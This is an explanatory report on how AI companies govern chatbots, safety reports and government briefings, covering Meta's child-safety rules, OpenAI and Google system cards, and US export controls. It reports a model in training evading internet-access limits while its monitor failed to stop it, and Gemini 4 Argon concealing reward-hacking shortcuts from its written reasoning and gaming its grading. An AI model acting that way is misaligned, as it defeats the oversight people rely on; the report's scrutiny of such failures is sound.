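Meta offers chatbots on its apps Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They include a general assistant, Meta AI, and "characters", which are chatbots with different personalities. The rules for them were in a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Reuters reviewed the document and Meta confirmed it was genuine, according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

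Staff and contractors who built and trained the chatbots used the standards to decide which answers to accept. An acceptable answer did not have to be "ideal or even preferable", so the examples marked the limit of what Meta would tolerate.

| Subject | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Children | Telling a shirtless eight-year-old that every inch of him or her is a masterpiece | Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable |
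| Race | A paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people" | Other hate speech |
| Living people | A false article saying that a British royal has chlamydia, with a note that it is untrue | The same article without the note |
| Violence | A picture of a boy punching a girl, in answer to "kids fighting" | A realistic picture of one small girl impaling another |

The document listed its approvers as Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist.

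Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the examples about children "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had asked about. The company declined to provide the new version of the rules, so outsiders could not check the correction.

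These passages had worked examples and a boundary at age 13, so somebody had thought about where the limit should be. A reviewer can easily miss a line in 200 pages, but if the passages were a mistake, three departments failed to catch it.

Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School pointed out that a company letting a user post something offensive is different from the company producing it itself. Social media companies have long had to decide which user posts to remove, but with a chatbot, the company's own product writes the text.

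### What staff had said in 2024

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta over the sexual exploitation of children on its platforms, and a January 2026 filing in the case made internal emails public. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) carries Reuters' account of them.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic chatbots that played characters under 18. He did not think such a product was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed that safety staff should push to block it because "it sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, who ran global policy until early 2025, worried that sexual conversation might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He predicted a backlash and asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known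 for".

The filing quoted other people's accounts of what Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted, but none of his own messages. According to one employee, he thought Meta should block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. A summary of a meeting on 20 February said he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach as a matter of "choice and non-censorship". In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision".

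Torrez argued that Zuckerberg had rejected his safety staff's advice. Stone accused Torrez of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even these emails showed Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit chatbots. Stone's reply answers Torrez on the characters that Sinha and Davis were discussing, since Zuckerberg apparently agreed with the two of them, but it does not address the parental controls.

### Changes at Meta and the New Mexico judgment

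After the Reuters report, Meta promised to update its chatbots to avoid simulated sexual conversations with minors, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. That did not satisfy Senator Edward Markey. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, he repeated his earlier request that Meta keep minors off its chatbots, listed the departments that had reportedly approved the standards, and called the episode "inexplicable".

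In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to switch off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see which topics came up. Staff had reportedly asked for much the same control 19 months earlier. The head of Instagram and the chief AI officer, not the policy department, signed the announcement, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025).

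On 23 January 2026, Meta went further, adding a note to the same post that said it would temporarily stop teenagers everywhere from using the characters while it built a new version. Its stated reason was that the parental controls should apply to the new version. Teenagers could still use the general assistant. Oreskovic (2026), in *Meta halts teen access to AI characters*, noted that Meta disclosed the change "quietly", days before the New Mexico trial.

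Chatbots were a small part of the trial, which was mostly about how Facebook and Instagram are designed and how they connect adults with children. In March a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer-protection law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million towards remedying the harm. This brought the total to $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

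The judge noted that Meta had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet showed "exasperated surprise" that people misused its chatbots. He thought Meta should have expected the misuse. In the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. He also ordered it to stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor, which covers the product that Sinha and Davis had opposed in 2024.

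The order lasts five years and applies only in New Mexico. Meta has no deadline for introducing the measures and has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

### Facebook's policy office and its content rules

Facebook employees had argued for years about whether the public-policy department should have a say over content. Joel Kaplan, a former aide to President George W. Bush, oversaw lobbying and government relations. Business Insider, citing Politico, reported that employees complained his involvement in content decisions protected powerful groups, especially on the political right. In 2018 Facebook shelved a project that encouraged users with different political beliefs to argue less angrily, partly because Kaplan worried that conservatives would call it biased, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox News.

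In December 2020, a data scientist who was leaving Facebook wrote an internal post, *Political Influences on Content Policy*, that later became public. According to the post, managers routinely consulted public-policy and communications staff about enforcing rules, writing new ones and designing the algorithms that rank posts. Those staff often blocked changes that could harm powerful politicians. In July 2020, for example, a set of changes to group recommendations was vetoed because it might upset political actors during the American election campaign.

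In the best-documented example, Facebook's head of public policy in India opposed labelling a politician who had posted hate speech a "dangerous individual". A Facebook spokesman acknowledged that she had raised the political fallout but said it "wasn't the sole factor" in letting him stay on the platform. Internal documents described by the Shorenstein Center placed India among five countries at "severe risk" or worse of societal violence.

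The data scientist also quoted current and former senior colleagues. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, objected that the department that set the platform's rules was also responsible for "keeping governments happy". The engineering lead for civic integrity wanted to separate the two functions because the same employees had to make clear, consistent choices about speech while also planning for governments' reactions. A commenter noted that Twitter already separated the two functions.

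Facebook's usual defence was that public-policy staff supplied translation, political context and advice on regulation. The data scientist replied that an independent team could do this, and proposed that public-policy staff handle relationships and explain decisions to outsiders, but not make them. Facebook also presented its approach as even-handed. *An Update on Senator Kyl’s Review of Potential Anti-Conservative Bias* (2019), which the company published, described the question as "whether we apply our own policies fairly to all sides". One colleague argued in reply to the data scientist that Facebook was already removing too much speech.

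Meta was still defending special care for prominent users in September 2026. Its longtime head of content policy told a jury in a separate New Mexico case that leaving some violating posts up for days during extra review was "less of a concern" than removing an acceptable post by a high-profile account, according to Law360's *Meta's Slow Content Reviews Not Biggest Concern, Jury Told*.

Facebook's defence is a good argument for asking public-policy staff for advice, since someone who knows Indian politics may well spot a mistake that an engineer in California would miss. It is a weaker argument for letting those staff block a decision, because they must later ask the same politicians for favours.

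### Approval and overruling

The Content Risk Standards indicate that public-policy staff still had a role in approving content rules when Meta moved from judging users' posts to writing rules for chatbots. The standards do not show what those staff said during the approval.

Meta's child-safety staff held the evidence of risk, although their emails contain professional judgements more than test results. By April 2025 there was also outside evidence, when the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role-play with users of all ages.

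*Who drafted the statement?* Nobody has said publicly who wrote the passages about children.

Each of the three departments may have been able to block the rules by refusing approval, or approval may have been a formality. According to the emails, Zuckerberg made the decision on parental controls.

Meta released the companions in early 2024 and did not announce the pause for teenagers until January 2026. It removed the passages about children only when a reporter asked about them.

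The document therefore shows that public-policy staff approved the rules, but the inference that they overrode technical objections is poorly supported. Engineering staff approved the same text, and Reuters reported no objection from an engineer. Reuters also did not report when the departments approved it, so the approval could have come before or after the emails from Sinha and Davis.

The attorney general chose the emails to win a case, so they may not be representative. If they are, Meta's leaders overruled its safety staff on parental controls, and the head of global policy was among those whose doubts did not change the outcome. Sinha, Davis and Clegg did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

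Another trial produced stronger evidence that people at Meta, in this case lawyers, had kept a finding from a decision-maker. In August 2026, states suing Meta in federal court in California showed that Instagram's in-house lawyers had removed data from a presentation on teenagers' safety before it reached Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The lawyers wanted to reduce his "litigation exposure risk". Mosseri testified that "this is all news to me", according to Law360's *'News To Me': Instagram CEO Unaware Its Attys Deleted Data*.

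### Meta's framework for catastrophic risks

Meta has separate rules for catastrophic risks. It published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 to keep a promise it made at the Seoul summit. If a model reached the "critical" threshold, Meta would stop development and restrict access to a few experts. If a model was "high" risk, Meta would limit access and add safeguards until the risk was moderate, according to IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*.

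Meta introduced the framework in an unsigned newsroom post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), which begins with economic competition and national strength before discussing hacking and weapons. Meta wrote that open-sourcing AI, meaning giving models away for others to run, is "essential for cementing America's position" as a technological leader. This is an argument for legislators, and policy staff may have written it, but Meta has not said who did.

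The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, credited Meta with keeping its promise but objected, in its piece *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, that the thresholds covered only misuse by people, and only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On a strict reading of "uniquely", a Meta model that could help someone make a pathogen would not count if a rival's model could do the same.

Kaplan, by then chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that Meta would not sign the European Union's Code of Practice, which asks signatories for a safety framework and reports on their models. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he said (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that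 he also said it could slow AI progress in Europe and hurt European companies. OpenAI had said the week before that it would sign.

Kaplan gave legal and economic reasons for the refusal, which are appropriate for a global affairs chief to give. He did not dispute a test result or say that Meta's models were safe. We don't know whether he consulted the staff who test the models, so the refusal is not evidence that policy staff displaced them.

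Meta has since replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which addresses both of the Center's criticisms. The new framework adds loss of control over AI to the risks it covers, and applies to models that would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. Under it, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model's risk level and decide on its release. They may consult several disciplines, including policy, engineering, security and law.

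On paper, policy staff therefore have less power over catastrophic risks than the approval list suggests they had over the chatbot rules. But the new framework covers only chemical and biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. A chatbot that flirts with a child instead falls under what Meta calls its "wider AI governance practices".

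## Who writes the risk reports published with new models

Companies write system cards for outsiders, and the cards are the closest many legislators and journalists get to the test results. Meta, by contrast, wrote its chatbot standards for its own staff and did not publish them. David Robinson, who led the work on OpenAI's cards, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that the company was not careful enough. Google published one report weeks after people had started using the model, and in another it disclosed an embarrassing mistake in training.

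### From test results to a published card

OpenAI's job postings and its Preparedness Framework describe most of the steps in producing a system card. The Safety Systems department, which also works on safeguards and release decisions, is responsible for the first step, testing. Testers make choices that affect the card, such as which version of a model to test and how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability.

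A safety transparency team then writes up the results. QbitAI's *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！* (2026), a Chinese report on Robinson's departure, places this team in the Trustworthy AI group within Safety Systems and compares it to a translator between engineers and the public. A card describes how OpenAI trained the model, which safety tests it ran, what the model can do in fields such as biology and hacking, which safeguards it has and what risk remains. Most cards are dozens of pages long.

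OpenAI was recruiting an editor for this work shortly before Robinson left. Its job posting, *Safety Transparency Editor*, calls for someone to "own the editorial quality" of system cards and related documents. According to QbitAI, the editor would shape each card's narrative and wording from the start of the project to publication. OpenAI also wants the team to explain "where uncertainty remains", which a summary can easily leave out. Another OpenAI posting, for people who write the rules on how models should handle risky requests, lists contributing to system cards and launch reviews among the duties.

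Wording matters most when a result is close to a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI reported that Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, was close to being able to help non-experts make known biological threats. Based on the same scores, OpenAI could truthfully have written instead that the model had not reached the High threshold, but that wording would not have given a health official a reason to prepare for the next model.

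Research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff review the card, and a program manager combines their comments. OpenAI expects the manager to ensure that every risk is "effectively and properly monitored, mitigated, or resolved", but its job posting does not specify which departments can delay a card. Lawyers have a particular reason to read the card because three states have passed laws that penalise materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They might remove a reassuring claim that the evidence does not support, or make an awkward admission vaguer.

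Communications staff work with the same researchers. OpenAI's communications department has a job called *Research Communications Manager, Safety* for someone who will "shape how OpenAI's safety research is understood" by journalists, policymakers and others. That phrase could mean arranging interviews or rewriting conclusions.

Two outside accounts suggest that such staff have had a say in what is published. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying wings had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. METR disclosed in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* (2025) that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of that report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. METR added that this was not true of its other published reports.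 The condition applied to an outside evaluator, so it does not show how OpenAI treats its own testers' drafts.

The final internal decision is more about the model than the report's text. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company had consolidated its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The group only advises, and the chief executive or a designee decides. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results for each tracked danger and its reasons for releasing a model. It may redact or summarise this material to protect safety or intellectual property.

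The same framework lets employees ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, and report a suspected breach. A tester who disliked a card could therefore compare it with the group's conclusions. But the framework does not give anyone final authority over the card's wording.

| Step | Who takes part | What can change | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Technical safety staff, outside testers | Which tests and which version of the model count | The testers |
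| Drafting | Safety transparency team, staff who write model rules | What the summary includes and how strongly it is worded | Testers, if they see the draft |
| Review | Research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff | Claims with legal consequences, details useful to attackers | Every department consulted, though OpenAI has not said who can block |
| Approval | Safety Advisory Group, chief executive or designee | Whether OpenAI releases the model, and with which safeguards | The board, which can reverse the decision |
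| Publication | Safety transparency and communications staff | Accompanying posts and briefings for journalists | Outside readers, after the fact |

Testers have the least influence over the report between drafting and publication. They know what the results mean, but five kinds of staff may comment on the text after them, and a small late edit can change a conclusion even if all the numbers stay the same.

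### Robinson's twelve launches

Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches during his three and a half years at OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). QbitAI reported that he described the reports as OpenAI's most detailed and comprehensive account of its technical safety work.

He also led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, according to ifanr's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026), another Chinese account. OpenAI did not name the framework's authors when it published it in 2025. Robinson may have been writing down what others had decided, so his role in the drafting does not show that he proposed the most disputed change, the removal of persuasion.

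Robinson appears to have held a policy-planning post at OpenAI before he joined the safety team, though press accounts of his resignation focus on his safety work. He also co-wrote *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI paper on how to manage AI that acts with little supervision. Brundage and Campbell, from OpenAI's early policy-research group, worked on it too.

If so, the move put a policy writer's skills in the department that ran the tests. Robinson could ask the people who had produced a number what it meant, and he did not answer to a department that had to win votes for a bill. This arrangement is better for accuracy than having global affairs explain finished results.

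Robinson could describe OpenAI's precautions and, as a drafter, help set the rules for them, but neither job let him decide how quickly the company released models, which was what he eventually objected to.

### The essay in The Atlantic

News of Robinson's departure came out before he had publicly explained it. He gave his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*). He praised his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but said that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not achieve the level of care he thought necessary (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

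Robinson criticized iterative deployment, which OpenAI had defended in its March 2025 statement of principles. He argued that releasing models and fixing problems afterwards guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow with the models' abilities. A chatbot that gives a rude answer does limited damage before its maker can correct it, but he asked readers to imagine AI agents that act like ransomware gangs, working without rest and locking hospitals out of their computer systems.

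One of his recent examples was the summer's break-in at Hugging Face, which happened without anyone at OpenAI knowing. OpenAI tightened its security and then reported another failure, in which a model still in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted employees but did not shut the model down automatically, although OpenAI had designed it to. Anthropic had admitted that a configuration error had switched off some of its protections, ifanr reported.

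Robinson then cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano had written that AI's rapidly growing abilities created a real risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future. If he is right, Robinson's conclusion follows, because trial and error works only when people can recover from their errors. A company that could make an irreversible error has to get things nearly right the first time.

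This is why he turned to the example of nuclear power plants and busy airports, whose operators assume that someone will eventually make a mistake and arrange the work so that one mistake does not cause a disaster. Robinson wanted frontier developers to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). For example, the alarm's failure to stop the model would have mattered much less if there had been a second, independent switch to cut the model's internet access.

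Robinson wrote that in his years at OpenAI he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or controlling risk in the financial system. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote.

The comparison has a weakness, which Robinson partly acknowledged. Backup systems can limit the damage from a bad model, but its makers cannot use them to find out whether it is bad. Nuclear engineers know how a reactor behaves and can calculate what happens when a pump fails, but nobody has a complete definition of alignment, which means that an AI model reliably does what people want. A model may behave well in a test only because it recognises the test. Robinson therefore also called for a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models.

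Robinson did not think that particular rules or new laws would be enough, because he thought the problem was cultural. He argued that Silicon Valley had succeeded through extreme confidence, while dangerous technology requires humility. A week later he told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI, in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

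An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. Constantin reported that OpenAI was also making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. The first three measures respond to the summer's failures. The last comes closer to addressing Robinson's complaint about speed, and OpenAI had some evidence for it, since it had just shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in its own safety tests. None of the four measures addresses his point about missing expertise. OpenAI could have rebutted that point by naming an experienced nuclear or aviation safety engineer on its staff.

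Many readers questioned Robinson's motives. The essay drew 146 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and the dominant view was sceptical. One commenter said they were tired of essays by people who leave AI companies after their stock options have paid out. Another proposed that such authors disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Defenders replied that only people with money can afford to speak. Disclosing share holdings and sales would be reasonable, but it would not show whether the shutdown failed or whether Robinson ever had a colleague from the nuclear industry.

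Published accounts of Robinson's essay mention no complaint that lawyers, lobbyists or communications staff altered his reports. He was well placed to make that complaint, so its absence counts slightly in OpenAI's favour. The essay is evidence that an accurate report can accompany a launch the report's author considers rushed, but not that policy staff displaced the testers.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

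Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025) that the model was an "experimental" release. She said Google had run safety tests and would publish the card when the model became generally available. But Google had already opened the model to free users of its Gemini app.

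| Date in 2025 | What Google published | Days after release |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The model, labelled experimental | 0 |
| 16 April | A short model card | 22 |
| 28 April | A longer document with results for dangerous abilities | 34 |

The first card did not satisfy critics. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, told TechCrunch that it was "very sparse" and had come out weeks after the model was made public. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, described "a race to the bottom" on safety and transparency.

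In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that outside experts had tested the model. The company gave the model to the British government's AI Security Institute only after releasing it, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025).

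Google's distinction between testing and publishing is a partly fair defence. If the tests took place before March, Google's own decision-makers could use them. But nobody outside the company could question the tests during the first weeks of use, when an objection might still have affected how widely Google offered the model. The word "experimental" describes a company's plans for a product and has little to do with the danger, since a person looking for help with an attack can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

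Like Google, OpenAI published late. It released Deep Research on 2 February 2025 and the system card on 25 February. There is no public evidence that policy staff caused either delay. The person who explained Google's delay worked on the product side.

### The training error in Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026 Google disclosed a mistake involving the written reasoning that Gemini 4 Argon produces before it answers. Outsiders would probably never have discovered the mistake. Safety staff read such reasoning, often with the help of other software, to catch a model planning something it should not do.

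AI models sometimes take shortcuts in training. Suppose a model has to write a program that sorts any list, but the grader checks it on only three lists. The model can pass by storing the three correct answers in the program. To discourage this, developers may subtract points when they catch it.

In one training run, Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid that penalty by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without writing about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) reported that openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 per cent after the error, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Someone relying on the reasoning to spot shortcuts would have missed the unmentioned ones.

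Google could have led with the 61 per cent figure and truthfully reported that openly discussed shortcuts had fallen by more than half. Readers would have concluded that the model had become more honest, when it had partly become harder to monitor. Only someone who had looked for unmentioned shortcuts could have known that the figure was misleading.

The disclosure is therefore evidence that Google listened to its technical staff. Google published their correction next to the flattering figure and disclosed that it had made the mistake itself. It also cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Other developers can use that lesson, and it does not support any obvious lobbying position. State laws now require reports on new models, but they do not specifically require accounts of training errors like this one.

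The admission is limited evidence that the testers had the power to insist on it, since a sympathetic editor may have let it through. Admitting an error it had already found did Google little harm and made the company look careful. The same report also included the reassuring result that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Google has not said who wrote the passage admitting the error or whether anyone wanted to leave it out.

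### What a card reveals about its authors

A good system card lists the tests the company ran, the model's scores, the threshold the company thinks the model has reached and the safeguards it added. A specialist can often check whether the conclusion follows from the numbers. If the card names outside testers, the reader can look for their own reports.

Readers usually cannot see who chose a report's conclusion. According to QbitAI, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra presented the model as the company's safest to date. That could be a tester's summary of the results or a phrase someone added for the launch. The claim also depends on what the company counts as safety, because a model can refuse more dangerous requests than its predecessor and still be harder to monitor. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, mentions that one of the three had investigated a drop in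 how well people could monitor the reasoning of Astra-class models.

Publishing drafts would settle many of these questions, but companies have legitimate reasons to keep them private, including details that would help an attacker. It would be easier to publish the names of the people who worked on each report. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credited the people who had worked on the system card, whereas many later cards carry only the company's name. A named tester can still come under pressure, but has a personal reason to object to a sentence the evidence does not support. A company could also state whether the lead testers approved the final text and publish any disagreement.

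Reports by outsiders offer another check. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for publication and for resolving disputes. If the assessors publish their own findings, readers can compare them with OpenAI's card and ask the company about any result that appears in only one.

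## Briefing governments on dangerous capabilities in 2026

Officials who wait for a system card learn about a model when everyone else does, sometimes weeks after its release. By then they can do little about it, so governments try to find out earlier by talking to a company's policy staff or testing the model themselves. In June 2026 the United States government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and then asked OpenAI to restrict a new one.

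### Talking to officials and testing with them

Policy staff can brief an official in an afternoon on what a new model can do, when the company plans to release it, who will get it first and what the company would like from the government. The official can ask about those plans, which a tester may know little about. But the company chooses which results to share, and the official usually cannot repeat a test.

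The main civilian body that evaluates AI models for the United States government is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In Britain, the AI Security Institute does this work. A company's test team gives the evaluators access to a model, preferably before release, and explains how its safeguards are meant to work. The evaluators run their own tests, tell the company's engineers about weaknesses and tell other officials how serious they are.

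Suppose a company tells a White House official that its new model finds security flaws "as well as a skilled professional". From that description alone, the official cannot tell whether the model needed one attempt or a thousand, or whether someone had already pointed it to the faulty lines of code. An evaluator can test this claim by giving the model fifty programs with known flaws and no hints, then counting how many flaws it finds.

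Government testing is slower than a company briefing, and fewer people see the results. Evaluators may get a model late, as the AI Security Institute did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also rarely decide what the government does next, so someone has to explain the scores to a minister, and an official's careless summary can mislead the minister even when the test was good. Briefings are more trustworthy when the government can also run tests, because its own evaluators may contradict a company that exaggerates or plays down a result.

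### What experts said in 2024 about company influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how companies influence American AI policy. They counted industry influence as regulatory capture only when it produced a policy against the public interest, so helping officials write a good rule would not count.

Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, and five with academics and other researchers. Six were with people at American advocacy groups, think tanks and a foundation, and four with people at European and British think tanks. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways to influence policy and asked what was missing and which mattered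 most in AI.

| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards some problems and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners and panels |
| Academic capture | 10 | Direct research agendas or promote particular researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Choose what to tell officials, and withhold or distort the rest |
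| Media capture | 7 | Influence what journalists publish |

A briefing on a dangerous model is most likely to go wrong through agenda-setting and information management. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that tells a regulator about its technology's benefits but leaves out the risks. They also cite press reports that many companies that supported regulation in public were much less supportive in private.

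The numbers count the interviewees who raised each channel and don't measure how much it changed any law. Wei's list may have prompted some answers, and the study left out company policy staff, who know best what happens in their meetings. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried about weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, which David Sacks later accused Anthropic of doing.

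These views date from early 2024, when no government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was enforcing a law on general-purpose AI. Newer work has not settled the matter. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed than Wei's interviewees were. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how regulators receive evidence through public comments. Unlike a private briefing, a written comment at least leaves a record that other experts can dispute.

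### Mythos and the June order

In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the law and security site Lawfare, Adam Conner argues that the United States now has a licensing system for AI models in all but name. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank highly critical of President Trump. He set out the events in more detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the think tank.

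In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had made a breakthrough in hacking ability. Models like Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could find serious flaws in software and exploit them without human help. According to an analysis on the legal site Mondaq, these models prompted a change of policy by the US administration, which had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day.

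Anthropic's technical finding therefore reached people who could act on it, but it is less clear who told them about it. Conner credits the announcement and does not say who at Anthropic briefed officials or what they showed them. Sarah Heck's Public Policy team or the Frontier Red Team could have given the briefings, or both together. Officials could also read the announcement themselves, so the private briefings may have added little.

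On 2 June, the president signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

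The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model it is still building would be covered. The developer can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help choose which partners get the model early. The 30 days end when those partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does.

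The order put an intelligence agency in charge of the most important decision and gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role. The government will share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company's testers may never learn why their model crossed the threshold. The thresholds in frontier safety frameworks are at least public, even if vague. The order's tests also cover only hacking, so a company that found its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to report that elsewhere.

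Lobbying affected how long the government's testers would have access. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, compares the signed order with a draft from May. The draft allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials, whom BGR does not name, pushed for 14 days, and the signed order specified 30. The law firm Pillsbury also noted reports that the White House had edited the order in response to industry concerns.

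Companies reasonably object to 90 days, which is a long wait for a developer that releases several models a year. A shorter period would also get defensive tools to hospitals and banks sooner, but it would give evaluators less time. By Wei's definition, cutting the period to 30 days would be capture only if 30 days is too short to protect the public, which depends on how long the classified tests take.

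### The export controls on Anthropic

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, issuing an export-control directive that suspended all access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5, according to an analysis by the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute.

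Export controls usually stop goods or technology from reaching other countries. This directive also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded that to comply, it would have to switch both models off for all customers, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). A company serving customers over the internet may have no quick way to check everyone's nationality.

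The directive could also have made it harder to settle the question it raised. If officials had wanted new tests of Mythos 5, the directive would have barred any foreign national on Anthropic's test team from running them.

On 30 June, Anthropic announced on X that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and said it would begin restoring access the next day. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department had reviewed the national-security concerns and that Anthropic had worked with the government. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026) also linked the ban to cybersecurity.

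Anthropic spoke in public through company statements. Neither Xinhua nor Conner names a person who negotiated for it or describes a test result that led the department to act or to stop. Anthropic's testers may have shown that the models were less dangerous than officials feared, the company may have added safeguards, or the department may have decided that cutting off American customers would do too much harm. Technical evidence would have changed the government's view of the models only in the first case.

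Politics makes the episode harder to interpret. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". Conner treats that history as a reason to distrust the government's motives, but he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Publishing some of the evidence would help outsiders judge whether the government was right about the model.

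### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

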